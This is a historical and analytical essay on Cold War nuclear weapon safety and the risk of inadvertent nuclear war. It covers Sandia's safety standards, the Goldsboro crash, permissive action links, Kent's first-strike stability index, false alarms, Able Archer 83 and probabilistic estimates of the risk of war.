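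Weaver, drawing on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013), describes a study that gave a much higher ten-year risk for bombs loaded on planes, one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb. These numbers closely match two in the last column of the table. They were probably the risks the wartime rates would have permitted, not predictions. The staff at Sandia Base thought such odds were too high for the smaller weapons and tightened the limits.

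Martin Hellman of Stanford University worked backward from the table's figures to infer the assumptions behind them. The acceptable rate rises by roughly the same factor from each row to the next, which fits the two-thirds power rule behind equivalent megatonnage. He then assumed that natural disasters killed an average of 500 Americans a year. To match that average, an explosion allowed once in 100,000 years would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. Hellman called this ridiculous and suspected sloppy work.

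He seems to have overlooked a safety margin. The 1957 report says that the wartime rates match normal disaster experience and that the peacetime rates are about a tenth of it. With that correction, the largest bomb would have to kill about 5 million people, which is conceivable if it exploded in a big city.

Hellman also doubted the premise that a nuclear accident is acceptable if it kills no more people than natural disasters do. He showed that the same rule would permit a nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans no more than once every 200,000 years. In a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, he put the actual risk at least 100 times higher. Staff at Sandia Base also had doubts about the premise. They expected the public to treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, and to blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists.

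A more serious problem is that the limits left out the risk that an accident could start a war with the Soviet Union. The 1957 report warns that an enemy might attack in the confusion after an accident, or that Americans might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. But the limits were based only on the deaths and damage from the explosion itself. Suppose one in every 1,000 accidental explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons started a war that killed 60 million Americans, a toll similar to several of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's estimates. At one such explosion every 125 years, this would add about 480 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as Hellman's figure for natural disasters. The one in 1,000 is illustrative, but even a small chance of war could outweigh all the deaths and damage the Army had counted.

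### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. The National Security Archive (2022) describes what Sandia engineers reported the next month. One bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped. The breakup pulled the lanyards connecting the aircraft to the other bomb. That bomb's parachute opened, its battery started, and it went through the normal arming steps as it fell. It did not detonate, because its Arm/Safe switch was set to "safe".

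In a 1969 memo quoted by Weaver, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He added that aircraft had carried other weapons with this switch in the wrong position because of short circuits or human error. Many such switches ran on a small motor powered by a 28-volt signal from the airplane, so a loose wire could turn one on. McNamara may have been referring to this in 1963 when he credited "literally the failure of two wires to cross", in minutes quoted by Common Dreams' *More we learn about nuclear past more accident seems likely* (2014).

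Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, gives a less alarming account that is also true. It says that safety devices prevented the weapons from arming. The engineers' reports prove that one switch setting stopped the second bomb in the North Carolina crash, but they can't show how likely a nuclear explosion was. A switch that turns on in half of such crashes could have left the same evidence as one that turns on in one of 1,000.

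Goldsboro is stronger evidence against the common practice of multiplying the failure chances of separate safety mechanisms as if they were independent. Some of the bomb's four mechanisms were meant to respond when it left the airplane, and the airplane's breakup operated or damaged three of them. An analyst who had given each mechanism a 1 in 100 chance of failing and multiplied the chances together would have put the chance of all four failing at one in 100 million.

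### One in a million

By the late 1960s different agencies were calculating the risk in incompatible ways. Some included the chance that an accident would happen, while others assumed that it already had. It was often unclear whether a probability applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set standards that remain essentially in force:

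- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million.

The last standard is possible because these weapons work by implosion. Detonators all around the explosive have to fire at the same moment to squeeze the nuclear material evenly. A blast that starts at one point will normally just break the weapon apart.

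The first two standards cover malfunctions before a weapon receives the signal that starts the arming process, so they don't cover a crew that sends this signal on purpose. They also apply to each weapon separately. If 30,000 weapons each just met the normal standard, the chance of at least one accidental explosion over their lifetimes would be about 1 in 33,000.

Sandia's new safety department found that existing methods could not show whether any weapon met Walske's precise figures. Its engineers began burning and crushing parts to see how they failed. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers could not predict every accident, so they looked for a design that would fail in a predictable order.

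Weapon designers put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. An arming signal can pass only through a "strong link", a switch that responds to one complicated pattern of signals. Power from a crossed wire won't operate the switch, and a wrong pattern locks it permanently. A hot enough fire could still destroy the barrier and the switch, so the design includes a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that melts at a lower temperature. However a fire started, it should disable the weapon before opening a path to the detonators.

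To meet the limit of one failure in a million accidents, designers combine separate sets of links and barriers. If two sets each fail in one accident out of 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in one out of a million. Engineers can test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, since about 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95 percent confidence. But if one accident in 100,000 is bad enough to defeat both sets together, the total risk rises to about 11 in a million. Elise Rowan, in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), warns that such connections between the sets may become visible only under severe stress, and that analysts can't be sure they have thought of every scenario.

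Weaver accepts that independence is harder to establish in more complex designs. He puts more trust in parts that fail safely without anyone having to act, backed by computer models and physical tests. That is a good argument for the design, but the one-in-a-million figure is inferred from assumptions about the parts rather than from an observed frequency.

### Always and never

The armed services needed weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, a requirement specialists call the "always/never" problem. Suppose a weapon can fire only if all of several switches close, and each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake and the same chance of sticking open when needed.

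| Switches | Chance that all close by mistake | Chance that the weapon fails in war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 1,000 |

If the switches fail independently, each added switch makes an accident 1,000 times less likely and causes only one more failure per 1,000 weapons in wartime. This looks like a good trade, but the loss of reliability was not negligible. One proposed bomb requirement in the 1957 report allowed the arming and fuzing system to fail in 1 weapon out of 200, and three such switches would use up more than half of that allowance.

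Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) disputes the idea that safety always reduces readiness, and suggests that safer weapons might let commanders keep forces at a higher state of alert. That is probably right, but having more weapons on alert also creates more chances for something to go wrong, which could offset part of the safety gain.

In the late 1950s Sandia wanted to add environmental sensors to missile warheads so that a mistake on the ground could not complete the arming circuit. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia added to the opposition by calling the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

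The strong and weak links met longer resistance. In 1974 the Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven air-delivered weapons had safety problems serious enough to require retirement or modification. According to William Stevens, who had led Sandia's safety work, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. When Sandia staff showed defense officials a board of burned and crushed parts, some of the officials got angry because they saw it as an attack on their management of the stockpile. Stevens was involved in these disputes, so his history may be hard on his opponents. But Weaver gives a similar account, and adds that the laboratories were also reluctant to make such expensive changes. In 1990 only half the stockpile had the new design.

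B-52s on alert carried one of the disputed weapons, a short-range missile. Senior officials avoided questions about its safety until Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* covered the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

The Air Force had already removed a larger source of accidents by ending its airborne alert, which kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock in the 1960s. One B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off, and the cleanup removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The Air Force ended the alert that year, partly because of the accidents.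 Reese also cites the alert's rising cost and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. By changing the nuclear balance, these missiles made the safety measure easier to accept.

### Guarding against people

A strong link will not stop someone who wants to detonate the weapon and can send the right signal. The 1961 Sandia report treats deliberate unauthorized acts separately from accidents and equipment failures. It lists several ways they could happen: a crew could act on bad local information or misread a nearby nuclear accident, a saboteur or a mentally ill person could get to a weapon, or an ally could seize American weapons on its soil.

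The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, so that a second person can stop a malicious act or catch a mistake. The Strategic Air Command applied the same idea in its bombers by adding a separate cockpit switch, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. The rule does not stop two people acting together, and one expert may find a way around it. A review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy proposed a fix, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought it inadequate, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

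The services check people's emotional stability and security clearance before letting them work with weapons. Screening is meant to keep out people who might misuse a weapon or handle it carelessly, but it can miss someone who becomes ill later. Abrams, in the journal *Science & Global Security*, cites a study in which 3.8 percent of nuclear submarine crew members needed a psychiatric consultation. Eight percent of those referred were psychotic, or about 3 in every 1,000 crew members. In a 1980 survey of military personnel, 27 percent of respondents had used drugs in the previous 30 days. The services seem to have resisted screening and the two-person rule less stubbornly than they resisted new switches, perhaps because neither adds a part to the weapon.

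Permissive action links (PALs) prevent anyone who has a nuclear weapon but lacks the code from using it. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among the people PALs guard against, and writes that concern about allies was the original reason for them. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed *NSAM 160*, a memorandum on putting PALs on nuclear weapons in NATO. Sandia engineers had recommended remotely operated coded switches in 1961, but warned that an enemy who interfered with such a system might disable a large part of the American force without destroying it.

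The Strategic Air Command had a similar worry. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, told McNamara decades later that the command had set the missiles' coded locks to all zeros, so that everyone knew the combination. McNamara had believed that the locks were enforcing central control, and said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged", according to the account reproduced in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?*. Blair recalled that his checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any other digit. The Air Force denied in 2014 that it had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, an outside analyst who counted the installed locks would have greatly overestimated how well the missiles were protected.

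On some Navy ships, the local commander kept a removable part that a weapon needed to work. The Navy considered this unacceptable for submarine missiles because they would take too long to make ready.

### Can safeguards make accidents more likely?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody fully understands, and failures spread before anyone can work out what is happening. A new safety device may prevent one failure, but it also makes the system more complex.

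The 1980 accident at Damascus, Arkansas, fits this description fairly well. During routine maintenance in a Titan II silo, a wrench socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced the missile's fuel tank. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* notes that this had never happened before and that there was no plan for handling it. The fuel exploded eight and a half hours later and killed one person. The accident is evidence that unpredictable failures happen, but the warhead survived this one and was recovered intact.

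Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic about organizations. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people do dangerous work with few serious accidents. In their view, organizations can be very reliable if leaders put safety first, staff train constantly, people lower down can act when they see a problem, and checks overlap enough to keep the system reliable even when a person or device fails.

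Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, compared these theories with the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and mostly supported Perrow's. He found many near misses, and organizations that had reasons to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. He later gave three reasons why adding backups can backfire: one event may disable them all, people may be less careful if they expect someone else to catch their errors, and leaders may take bigger risks because they feel protected. The B-52 that crashed near Thule was a kind of backup, watching over an early warning radar base so that commanders could tell an attack from a communications failure. If one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion near the base, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

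Stevens's history also describes computerized launch exercises that the Army planned for its Pershing II missile, in which the countdown stopped one second before takeoff. The exercises were meant to prevent human error, but Stevens feared they could make a deliberate unauthorized launch easier. Captain John Wagner's solution was a safety device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal. The laboratories also worried about emergency procedures for destroying weapons before an enemy could seize them, because blowing up one weapon's conventional explosives might detonate others nearby. They called this problem POPCORN.

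No American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and Weaver dates the last official nuclear weapon accident to 1980. Optimists can cite this record, and participants in a 2012 workshop of outside experts were generally not very worried about warhead safety. But as Sagan would point out, a period without explosions is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event. The United States also had fewer weapons after the Cold War and no longer flew them on airborne alert, which may help explain the lack of later accidents.

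Perrow's objection seems stronger against alerts, exercises and rules than against the strong and weak links. A weak link melts whether or not anyone understands the fire, although designers can still be wrong about how it will behave. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman III silo in Wyoming and found that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier, leaving the warhead undamaged. The year before, the Air Force had mistakenly shipped six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, where they sat unguarded for hours. Better wiring inside the warheads would not have helped, because the checks that failed were ones people were supposed to make.

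## How did analysts assess a war that neither side intended?

Coded locks and safety switches could not stop leaders from ordering an attack if they wrongly believed one was coming. Analysts studied this danger, called inadvertent war, in two main ways. From the late 1950s they compared what a country would lose by striking first with what it would lose by waiting. Much later, a few researchers used records of false alarms to estimate how often leaders might fire on a mistaken warning. One of the most detailed estimates put the risk between 0.02 and 7 percent a year.

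### The fear of going second

Albert Wohlstetter thought that vulnerable nuclear forces could invite an attack, and he worried mainly about a deliberate Soviet one. He had directed RAND's research on strategic air power and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, advised the American delegation at a Geneva conference on reducing the risk of surprise attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling saw that the same weakness could drive the owner of the force to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up in a war because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. He gave the example of an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

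In the earlier two-country example, A and B each had 100 missiles in silos, with three warheads on each missile. Suppose each country also has 60 cities, and one warhead destroys one city.

- If both wait, neither loses anything.
- If A strikes first, B has about 12 warheads left, and A loses 12 cities.
- If A waits and B strikes first, B still has 99 warheads, and A can lose all 60 cities.

Let p be the probability that A's leaders assign to B being about to attack. They lose 60p cities on average if they wait and 12 if they strike first. Striking first therefore loses them fewer cities on average if p is above 12 ÷ 60, or 20 percent, even though they would much rather have peace.

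Fear of the other side's fear can push p over that line. Suppose A's leaders see a 10 percent chance that B has already decided to attack. That alone would not make them strike. But they also see a 15 percent chance that B, if it has not decided, is unusually nervous and would strike at a 10 percent risk. A nervous B would also see a 10 percent chance that A has decided to attack, so it would strike. The total risk to A is 10 percent plus 15 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 23.5 percent, and now even calm leaders in A do better by attacking. Calm leaders in B reach the same conclusion about A. On these numbers, there is a 59 percent chance that both governments are calm and had no plan to attack. Schelling called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect.

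The problem disappears if each side moves 30 missiles to submarines, as before. A then loses all 60 cities no matter which side strikes first, so it gains nothing by hurrying.

Government analysts were working on similar mathematics. A top secret American paper, *Stability* (1958), used a model of surprise attack and retaliation to judge which inspection schemes would best protect missile forces.

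### Accidents and decisions

Two years later, Schelling complained that novelists had thought harder than analysts about how a war might start by mistake. He especially admired Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to commit his country to a war he thinks is inevitable. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) argued that a meteor on a radar screen or a madman at an air base could not start a war unless somebody then decided to fight. Governments therefore had to consider what their rivals would decide after an accident, as well as how to prevent one.

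This made some military strengths look less useful. An American ability to destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike might impress Soviet leaders in ordinary times, but in a panic they were deterred by the damage the United States could still do after absorbing an attack.

Schelling also distinguished forces that have many accidents from forces that are likely to turn an accident into a war. His example was the Air Force's airborne alert. He was willing to suppose that it caused more crashes. But a surprise attack could not destroy bombers already in the air, so American leaders could take longer to check an ambiguous warning. Soviet leaders who knew this could also be calmer. The argument is good, although the later crash near Thule showed that the alert could itself create an ambiguous warning.

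Schelling worried about quick launches, and Iurii Mozzhorin raised the same worry in Moscow six years later. A government that depends on warning may have only minutes to choose between risking a war over a false alarm and risking its ability to retaliate. Better warning systems also competed for money with silos and submarines that could survive an attack without warning.

Reducing the number of weapons would mean fewer accidents, but a small force might also be easier to destroy, which would make its owner more nervous. Schelling (1980), in a reissue of his 1960 book *The strategy of conflict*, wrote that concern about surprise attack could completely reverse the usual disarmament view that fewer missiles are better. If an attacker can destroy 80 percent of the other side's missiles, a country with 100 keeps 20 for retaliation, while a country with 25 keeps only five.

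Ending an emergency could also be dangerous. If both countries had gone on high alert after an accident, the first to relax might expose itself to attack, while staying on alert would make further accidents and misunderstandings more likely. Schelling wanted governments to work out in advance how to stand down together.

### The first-strike stability index

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, turned this reasoning into a measure in the 1980s. In a 2008 memoir published by RAND, where he worked after leaving the service, Kent wrote that the usual test of deterrence had long bothered him. The test compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose if nothing happened, which was zero. Even a fairly small number of American weapons could make attacking look like the worse choice. But in a crisis, leaders on both sides might compare attacking with waiting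 and perhaps being hit first.

Kent and his colleagues worked through the comparison in four steps:

1. They let one side attack the other's weapons, starting with the targets that offered the best return, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground. Missiles in hardened silos came later, and submarine patrol areas came last.
2. They stopped when further attacks on weapons would barely reduce the retaliation, and counted what each side had left.
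3. They converted the remaining weapons into damage to what each country valued. For the Soviet Union this meant its population, its war industry, its leaders and the forces it could send to fight in nearby regions.
4. They repeated the calculation with the other side striking first.

The first two steps produced what Kent called drawdown curves, which plot the weapons that remain on each side as the attack continues. Kent had been using them since about 1970. The full calculation gives four costs, because each country has one cost for striking first and another for striking second. In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Kent and David Thaler combined them into an index:

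Index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

Each ratio corresponds to the threshold in the example, the probability of attack above which a country does better by striking. When A and B keep all their missiles in silos, both ratios are 12 ÷ 60, or 0.2, and the index is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. With submarines at sea, both ratios and the index are 1, and neither side gains by striking first.

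The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's 1963 figures can be used to estimate a rough historical value for the index, if deaths stand in for Kent's broader measure of damage. In the hypothetical 1964 war, the United States lost 63 million people if it struck first and 93 million if it struck second, a ratio of 0.68. The Soviet Union lost about 140 million either way, a ratio of 1. The index would be about 0.68, which fits the view at Kennedy's meeting that a preemptive strike had become futile. Even so, an American president who was nearly certain of a Soviet attack could have saved 30 million Americans by striking first.

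*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) found no undue instability in the forces of the time. It also found that simply cutting both arsenals would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and where each country based them mattered more than the totals. This calculation, based on actual forces, supported Schelling's point about numbers.

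Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that stability was robust but that a nationwide defense on either side would generally erode it. The two-country example shows one reason. A defense that could stop only 12 warheads would be nearly useless to A against a full attack, but if A struck first, it could stop B's entire retaliation, and A would suffer no damage. Kent and Thaler thought some level of defense might stop an accidental or unauthorized launch without causing this problem, but that the first phase of the planned American system probably exceeded that level.

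This index is the clearest case of a Cold War balance measure built around a shared danger. A count of warheads or throw-weight makes one side's gain look like the other's loss, but the index can fall for both sides when one acquires a better first-strike weapon, because its rival then has more to lose by waiting. Kent thought reducing the chance of nuclear war should be the main purpose of arms control and was surprised to find that few people agreed.

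Psychological stress, bad information and mistaken ideas about the enemy's intentions could all make a crisis worse, but Kent's index leaves them out because he did not believe anyone could quantify them. The index also does not estimate how often crises or false alarms happen. It measures the advantage of striking first, not the size of the disaster, so it can equal 1 even when both countries would lose everything.

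### False alarms

The American warning system produced possible signs of attack about once a week, and in some years nearly every day. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the system, handled them in stages. The figures below come from *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

| Stage | What set it off | How often, 1977–83 |
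|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | One sensor system detected a possible launch | 43 to 255 times a year |
| Threat assessment conference | A second system seemed to confirm it | Twice a year in three of the seven years, never in the others |
| Missile attack conference | NORAD had high confidence in the threat, and the president had to decide | No known case |

Comparing satellite and radar data was a sensible way to filter out false alarms, since a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will usually not cause one in the other. But some false alarms began outside the sensors. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes how, in 1979, a training tape ran on NORAD's warning computers and showed a large Soviet missile strike. In 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false reports of missiles heading for the United States. In both cases, officers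 checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack.

The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when warning satellites registered reflected sunlight as American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning was sound, though another officer might have reported the launches as real.

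The checks against false alarms were weaker in a crisis, so the fact that nobody fired in these incidents is only limited evidence that the checks worked. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the general danger of war, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. When tensions were high, intelligence could count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could supply the other. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might cause a sensor failure, and was prepared to treat an unexplained failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. False alarms were therefore most likely to convince officers during a crisis, when leaders were also most likely to act on them.

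### The war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders were already looking for signs of an American attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide effort to find them, called RYAN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad watched for signs such as unusual activity at government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that he and his colleagues reported signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not find them alarming.

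RYAN also included a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 review. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a Soviet score, with the United States fixed at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe from attack at 60 or above, but by 1984 the score was 45.

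The KGB also used this measure of the balance to judge the danger of war. Using it this way rested on the doubtful assumption that the United States would probably attack if it got far enough ahead. In the mid-1960s the United States had led on every simple measure of nuclear forces and had not attacked. A falling score could also make harmless signs from abroad seem more sinister, and officers instructed to find such signs would keep supplying them.

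In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that the Soviet Union suspended air traffic during the exercise and kept its forces at heightened readiness until it ended. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the alert of Western forces. This was probably the safest choice, but he did not know at the time how frightened some Soviet officials may have been.

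The advisory board's 109-page review, dated 15 February 1990, cited a memorandum from Perroots and concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) obtained the review after a 12-year effort and regards it as the strongest evidence that the danger was real. The board had much better access to American intelligence than outside historians did, but it was still interpreting Soviet thinking from a distance. It disagreed with a 1984 CIA review that had played down the danger. American intelligence reports from 1983 and 1984 had also reached varied conclusions about how anxious Soviet leaders were.

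Some historians doubt that war was close. Simon Miles, who used archives from the former Soviet bloc, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Moscow recognized Able Archer as an exercise and that the KGB was still developing RYAN at the time. Sergei Akhromeev, then a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, later said he did not remember Able Archer but recalled worrying about the larger series of NATO exercises it belonged to. Other critics have called the literature on the scare an "echo chamber" based on inadequate research.

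Soviet documents that the National Security Archive later published, including a speech by the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, show only that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a first strike under cover of the exercises. That fits what former officers told John Hines in the early 1990s. None of this shows that anyone was about to order an attack, and the sceptics seem right that the evidence for that is thin.

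Even on the sceptics' account, Able Archer exposed a weakness in how Washington assessed the risk. Barrett calls the episode a one-sided crisis, in which only one country thinks there is a crisis. An American analyst who estimated the danger from American alert levels would have seen little unusual that autumn.

### Putting a number on the risk

Engineers often use a fault tree to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. They start with the disaster and work down to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events could cause the disaster alone, they add the rates. If several events must occur together, they multiply the rate of the first by the probabilities of the rest.

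Barrett and his two colleagues built such a tree for a war between the United States and Russia. In its simplest branch, a false alarm occurs, it seems serious enough to reach the leaders, and they launch missiles in response. These were some of the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis between the two countries | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis, as one crisis in 50 years |
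| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Low-level alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Alarms that a second sensor seems to confirm | 0 or 2 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Launch in response to a top-level false alarm | A wide range | No known launch |

They also had to estimate the chance that operators would fail to explain a low-level alarm before leaders ran out of time. If the average alarm takes y minutes to resolve and leaders have w minutes, that chance is e^(−w/y), where e is about 2.718. Suppose the two countries together have 300 low-level alarms a year, or about 16 during a 20-day crisis, and the average alarm takes two minutes to resolve. If leaders have ten minutes, the chance that at least one alarm during the crisis will go unexplained in time is about 10 percent. If they have four minutes, it is almost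 90 percent. These timings are illustrative, but they show why missiles on submarines near an enemy's coast could be so dangerous even if nobody fired them, since they left leaders less time to resolve an alarm.

The computer drew 10,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges. The average result was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis lowered the average to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

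The least certain input was how leaders would behave. Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule under which something that has not happened in n opportunities has an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had reached the top level, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile to Russian radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. With n = 1, the rule gives a one in three chance of launching the next time, which seems much too high for a quiet year. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that some of their inputs were probably overestimates, but also that they had omitted other ways a war could start by mistake.

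The model was more useful for comparing remedies. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 percent a year, and if both did, it fell to 0.3 percent. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time, without either knowing when the other had done so, cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.5 percent. These comparisons still depend on the assumptions about timing and behavior, but an error that affects every option equally matters less to the ranking than to the risk estimates themselves.

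Kent's index measured how much a country would save by striking first, but it left out false alarms. The fault tree that Barrett and his colleagues used counted false alarms but did not make the chance of a launch depend on that saving. In principle, an analyst could combine the two calculations, so that leaders with vulnerable missiles were treated as more likely to act on an alarm.

Analysts were late to estimate the probability of an unintended war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) found only a handful of attempts in seven decades to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war. Barrett wrote separately that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war. By contrast, the Pentagon had calculated the survival of missile silos in great detail by the 1970s.

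### Why decades without nuclear war prove little

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1 percent a year. He dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, so 66 years had passed without such a war when he wrote. If the risk is the same every year and each year is independent, the chance of avoiding war for n years is (1 − yearly risk)^n. The table applies this formula to those 66 years and to the 85 years that a child born today might expect to live.

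| Yearly risk | Chance of 66 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 8% |
| 1% | 52% | 57% |
| 2% | 26% | 82% |
| 5% | 3% | 99% |

At a risk of 1 percent a year, the world would have had about an even chance of getting through those 66 years. The peaceful record is therefore little help in distinguishing 1 percent from 0.01 percent, although it is good evidence against 5 percent. Over a lifetime, the chance of nuclear war would be 57 percent at an annual risk of 1 percent and less than 1 percent at 0.01 percent.

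Hellman tries to get more information from near misses. He compares deterrence to the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when debris burst a tire, the tire ruptured a fuel tank, and the fire brought the plane down. An analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died, because Concorde tires had already been failing at least ten times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a fuel tank.

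The most important nuclear near miss is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If a similar crisis happened once every 50 years, those odds alone would give a risk of war of about 0.7 to 1 percent a year. This is only a rough check on Hellman's figure, because Kennedy was guessing and a war might have stayed non-nuclear.

Historians also disagree about what happened in some near misses. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman thinks it would be reasonable to put the chance of firing at about 25 percent. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm an angry captain who never came close to using the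 weapon.

Baum and his colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars and identified 14 ways one could begin. They could have assigned each incident a probability, as Hellman did for the submarine, but decided this would involve too much guesswork. They cite one study that found many of these incidents had come quite close to nuclear war, and another, by Bruno Tertrais, that found none had done so since 1945.

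## How did assessment feed arms control and cooperation on safety?

Cold War assessments fed arms control in two main ways. Comparisons of the nuclear balance gave negotiators something to count, and studies of surprise attack gave them a reason to limit missile defenses. Agreements about accidents and misunderstandings came more from frightening incidents than from calculation. They required less of each side than the limits on weapons did, and the one on incidents at sea probably has the best record of any of these agreements.

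Around 1960, specialists defined arms control as any cooperation between rivals that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not it reduces weapons. The 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* calls arms control an extension of strategy "in the direction of collaboration with potential enemies".

### Cooperation between enemies

In the 1950s, most Americans treated military strength and disarmament as opposites. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that anyone who saw common interests with Moscow risked sounding soft on communism. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin rejected this division in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), arguing that enemies share interests even in military policy, where the conflict seems sharpest, because both can lose a nuclear war. Good defense policy and good arms control would therefore often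 call for the same measures, such as missiles that could survive an attack, so that a country did not have to fire them quickly.

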